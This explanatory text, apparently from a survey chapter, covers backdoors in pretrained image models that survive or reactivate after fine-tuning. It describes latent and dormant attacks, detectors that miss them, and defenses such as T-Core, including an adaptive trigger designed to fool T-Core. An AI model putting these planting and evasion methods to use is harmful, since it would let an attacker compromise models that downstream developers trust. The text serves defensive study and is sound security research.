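$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Each adjustment is a multiple of $x_i$, so training changes $w$ only within the span of the new images, as in the theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

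In the earlier three-feature example, a starting weight of −5 on the feature that detects the white square stayed at −5 throughout clean training. An attacker who publishes the weights can set it to +5. After any amount of clean fine-tuning, an ordinary battery still scores −1, but a battery with a white square scores 4 and is classified as paper.

A penalty on large weights would shrink the backdoor, but perhaps very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a typical penalty of 0.0005, each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.999995. After 10,000 steps, the weight of 5 would still be about 4.76.

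The argument is less exact for a real network, because the developer replaces the head and full fine-tuning changes the features. The filters that detect the trigger may survive, but the new head determines which class their output supports. It is therefore harder for an attacker to force a particular class than to cause errors.

### Yellow squares in ImageNet

To test how much of a planted pattern survives retraining, Salman and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on clean ImageNet and others on versions with a yellow square added to some of the dog photographs, leaving the labels correct. They then retrained the networks on various smaller datasets, none of which contained the square.

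Their ASR is the share of correctly classified test images that the network misclassifies once the square is added. Any wrong class counts, so these rates are not comparable with the targeted ASRs in most other studies. A network with clean pretraining also has an ASR above zero by this measure, because the square can cover part of the object or otherwise disrupt classification.

With frozen features, the attack success rate was consistently higher after backdoored pretraining than after clean pretraining. Full fine-tuning reduced the gap but did not close it. Salman and colleagues plot these rates in bar charts without listing the values, so the size of the effect is less clear than its direction. When they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with other networks, the backdoor still transferred with frozen features, but with full fine-tuning all of these networks were less vulnerable to it than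 ResNet-18.

Adding more squares to the pretraining data made the original ImageNet network more sensitive to the square, as expected. But after retraining on a new task, the attack success rate (ASR) showed no clear relationship with the number of squares. An attacker therefore can't assume that poisoning more of the pretraining data will produce a stronger backdoor in the final model, at least for this kind of attack.

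Salman and colleagues also added the square to the new training images at random across all classes, so that it no longer predicted the class. This removed the effect under full fine-tuning but not with frozen features. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* also reports that relatively minor interventions can correct biases that a fine-tuned model inherits. To remove a deliberate backdoor this way, though, the developer would have to know or guess the trigger.

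Even weights that nobody has attacked can respond to trigger-like patterns. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, but CIFAR-10 does not. When Salman and colleagues overlaid a chain-link pattern on CIFAR-10 test images, networks with ordinary ImageNet pretraining shifted their predictions heavily toward particular classes, with either frozen features or full fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not show this shift. A chosen trigger may therefore already resemble something in the pretraining data, which is another reason to measure the ASR of an unpoisoned fine-tuned network.

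### How survival depends on the retrained layers

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed an attack against developers who freeze most of the network. In their *latent backdoor*, the target class doesn't yet exist in the published model. The attacker ties the trigger to internal features typical of that class, at a layer the victim will probably leave frozen. When the victim adds the class and trains on clean examples of it, the new head learns to associate those features with the class, which makes the backdoor work.

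In the recycling example, the attacker could publish a general image model in which a white square produces features like those of paper. The published model would have no "paper" output, so a test of its existing classes would not find the backdoor. The backdoor would start working once the company trained a head with a "paper" class.

The attack works only if the layers up to the chosen one stay unchanged. Yao and colleagues note that a publisher can encourage this by recommending which layers to freeze, and that Google and Facebook tutorials at the time suggested training only the last layer. Of the four defenses they tested, only tuning several layers was effective, and it could reduce clean accuracy. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) report that the attack success rate fell from 99% to 0% when the victim tuned every layer, including those before the implanted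 one.

Full fine-tuning is therefore much safer than frozen-feature training against this attack. But when the pretrained weights were clean and the task data was poisoned, training more layers often made the backdoor easier to learn. A developer who trusts neither the weights nor the data can't guard against both attacks just by choosing how many layers to retrain.

Other backdoors survive clean fine-tuning. Truong and colleagues found that further training on clean data usually removed most of a backdoor, but Schneider and colleagues report that their ImageNet backdoors withstood a comprehensive set of defenses, including fine-tuning on a small trusted dataset. That defense keeps the original classes, so a backdoor can survive it more easily than when a developer fits a new head for another task. Wei (2023) describes an attack that needs no training data. In tests on images, faces and speech,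 the backdoor passed to all the models fine-tuned from the altered one. The drop to 0% for latent backdoors is a result for one attack, so it does not show that full fine-tuning cleans a downloaded model.

### Backdoors that stay dormant until fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues studied a backdoor that is almost undetectable in the published model but becomes active when the victim fine-tunes the model. The victim uses clean data and can update every layer. The attacker controls neither the data nor the training.

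However, the attacker has to anticipate the kind of task and the target class, and needs a small collection of similar images. To attack the recycling company, the attacker would have to expect a waste-sorting model with a "paper" class and collect some pictures of waste. In the main experiments, the attacker's images did not overlap with the victim's.

In one test, the victim fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet to classify remote-sensing images into 45 classes, and the target class was "parking lot". The table compares the new attack's results with those of three earlier attacks, all averaged over five runs.

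| Attack | ASR in the published model | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.1% |
| Finetuning-Activated Backdoor | 97.3% | 22.4% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0% | 12.3% |
| Latent Backdoor | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The fine-tuned Poison-then-Hide model had a clean accuracy of 93%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed a problem. The 95% interval for its attack success rate extends less than two points each way, and chance can't explain its lead over the earlier attacks. Those attacks were at a disadvantage because they were designed for new tasks that resemble the old one or for fine-tuning that leaves some layers frozen. But full fine-tuning on a new kind of image is common, so the difference matters in practice.

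The backdoor also worked when the attacker's and victim's images came from different datasets. Here Jin and colleagues report a stricter measure alongside the usual ASR. It counts only images from other classes that the model did not assign to the target class before the trigger was added.

| ResNet-50 test | Poison-then-Hide, usual ASR | Poison-then-Hide, stricter ASR | Latent Backdoor, usual ASR | Latent Backdoor, stricter ASR |
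|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-sensing images from another dataset | 94.1% | 87.5% | 5.4% | 0.1% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 91.9% | 71.8% | 57.0% | 1.9% |

The tissue task has only two classes, tumor and no tumor, and the usual measure of attack success rate (ASR) includes images that already belong to the target class. This makes the latent backdoor look moderately successful even though the trigger changed hardly any predictions. Poison-then-Hide still has a high ASR in both tests under the stricter measure.

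An attacker who publishes a poisoned model can't expect it to work against every later user. A smaller ResNet had a stricter ASR of 45% on photographs of house numbers, but 0.04% when the victim fine-tuned it on handwritten digits instead, although the ten classes were the same. The backdoor can also disappear if the victim's data contains most of the images that the attacker poisoned, with correct labels.

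### Inspecting a checkpoint before use

Testing a downloaded checkpoint for backdoors before fine-tuning it could miss a dormant one. Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and DECREE, two detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model itself, on five published ResNet-50 models containing the dormant backdoor. Neither detector flagged any of them. After fine-tuning, Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five, but the real target class was not among its five most suspicious classes. DECREE again flagged none.

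Five models are a small sample, since a detector that caught 45% of such backdoors would still miss all five about 5% of the time. The results show that passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe, but they don't show that the detectors never work.

Attempts to remove the backdoor without first detecting it gave mixed results. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, reduced the fine-tuned model's ASR from 87% to 20%, but clean accuracy fell from 93% to 62%. More training on clean data restored the accuracy to 92%, but the ASR rose again to 48%, so measuring it only after pruning would have overstated how well the defense worked.

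MIMIC, which trains a cleaned copy of the encoder with the help of a reference encoder, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to below 4%. After further clean fine-tuning, the ASR rose again to between 7% and 47% on average, depending on which model was cleaned and which reference was used. The lower figures came from using a reference known to be clean, but a developer who has such an encoder could usually use it instead of cleaning the poisoned one.

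One defense, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five poisoned CLIP models and reduced their attack success rate to about 2%, with a clean accuracy of 95%. It is specialized for a family of models that learn from images and captions, and doesn't work on a ResNet.

A developer should therefore repeat any inspection after the last round of fine-tuning, including fine-tuning done as part of a repair. Because inspection is unreliable, checking where the weights came from also matters more. But even a trusted publisher may have trained on poisoned images without knowing it.

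### A defense that trusts neither the weights nor the data

*Secure Transfer Learning* proposes T-Core, a defense for developers who don't know whether the encoder, the task data or both contain a backdoor. Many older defenses look for signs of poisoning, but these signs can change when the developer trains only a head. In one CIFAR-10 test with a clean encoder, a method that clusters features found 72% of 1,250 poisoned images. With the remaining 350 or so, the attack success rate was still 76%, down from 92%. T-Core instead starts by looking for a small number of images that are very likely to be clean.

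1. **Choose the first trusted images.** The program trains a head on all the data and examines how several layers represent each image. Within each class, it looks for images that belong to the largest cluster in every layer and keep the same close neighbors from layer to layer. It selects 1% of the class.
2. **Add more trusted images.** It trains the network to get the trusted images wrong while it learns the rest. This disrupts what the network knows about ordinary images, so other clean images tend to have large errors, while poisoned ones still benefit from the trigger. The program adds images with the largest errors until it trusts 10% of the dataset.
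3. **Find suspicious channels in the encoder.** It damages the network's accuracy by changing the normalization layers, then measures which channels (the outputs of individual filters) help most to restore accuracy on the trusted images. It resets the 10% that help least to random weights.
4. **Retrain.** It trains a new head and the reset channels on the trusted images, gradually adds images that look consistent with them, and stops at 90% of the dataset.

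For the recycling company, T-Core would start with a set of 100 photographs, expand it to 1,000 and finish with 9,000. Ideally, the 1,000 photographs left out would include all 50 doctored ones.

The main tests used ResNet-18 encoders pretrained without labels, with five attacks on the encoder and seven on the task data. Poisoned images usually made up 20% of the target class. In the first step, the program chose only clean images in 212 of 225 tests. The next table gives some results for the whole defense. ImageNet-10 has ten ImageNet classes and about 10,060 training images, almost the same size as the recycling company's dataset.

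| Location of the backdoor | Task data | Clean accuracy, before → after defense | ASR, before → after defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | STL-10, 5,000 images | 76.6% → 55.2% | 98.5% → 4.3% |
| Encoder | Traffic signs, 39,209 images | 80.8% → 90.9% | 99.6% → 3.9% |
| Encoder | ImageNet-10 | 82.4% → 72.8% | 58.5% → 1.0% |
| Task data | ImageNet-10 | 85.1% → 80.5% | 92.9% → 3.9% |
| Both, same trigger | ImageNet-10 | 82.5% → 81.5% | over 92% → under 5% |
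| Both, different triggers | ImageNet-10 | 83.8% → 82.4% | encoder 57.5% → 2.0%, task data 26.7% → 4.6% |

T-Core reduced the ASR to a few percent in all of these cases, but its effect on accuracy varied widely. Accuracy fell by 21 points on STL-10, probably because the dataset is small. The defense leaves out a tenth of it and may not find enough varied clean images to start from. On ImageNet-10, accuracy fell by 1 to 10 points. A company with 10,000 photographs can therefore expect some loss, and one with a few hundred might end up with a model too inaccurate to use.

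Only the head of the undefended network was trained, while the defended network also had a tenth of its channels retrained, so the 10-point gain on traffic signs does not show that removing a backdoor improves accuracy. An undefended network with the same trainable channels would be a fairer baseline.

The results also depend on when the defense stops adding images. In a CIFAR-10 test with a blended trigger, stopping at 90% of the dataset let in 13 poisoned images and gave an ASR of 6%. Stopping at 95% let in 88 and gave an ASR of 79%. A developer would not know how many images were poisoned, so could not easily choose the best stopping point.

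An attacker who knows how T-Core works can weaken it. In another test, the attacker had the encoder and the task data and designed a trigger to make poisoned images resemble those that T-Core selects as trusted. The ASR after the defense was 6% when the trigger could change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale of 255, 13% at 8, 21% at 12 and 93% at 16. At a limit of 16, 38 poisoned images were among the first that T-Core selected as trusted.

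T-Core took about 18 minutes on CIFAR-10, so computing time is unlikely to rule it out. It is less clear whether it works against dormant backdoors. The five encoder attacks it was tested against are all older than Poison-then-Hide, and T-Core was not among the seven defenses that Jin and colleagues tested. It keeps 90% of the encoder's channels, and a backdoor that survives fine-tuning of the whole network might survive in those channels.
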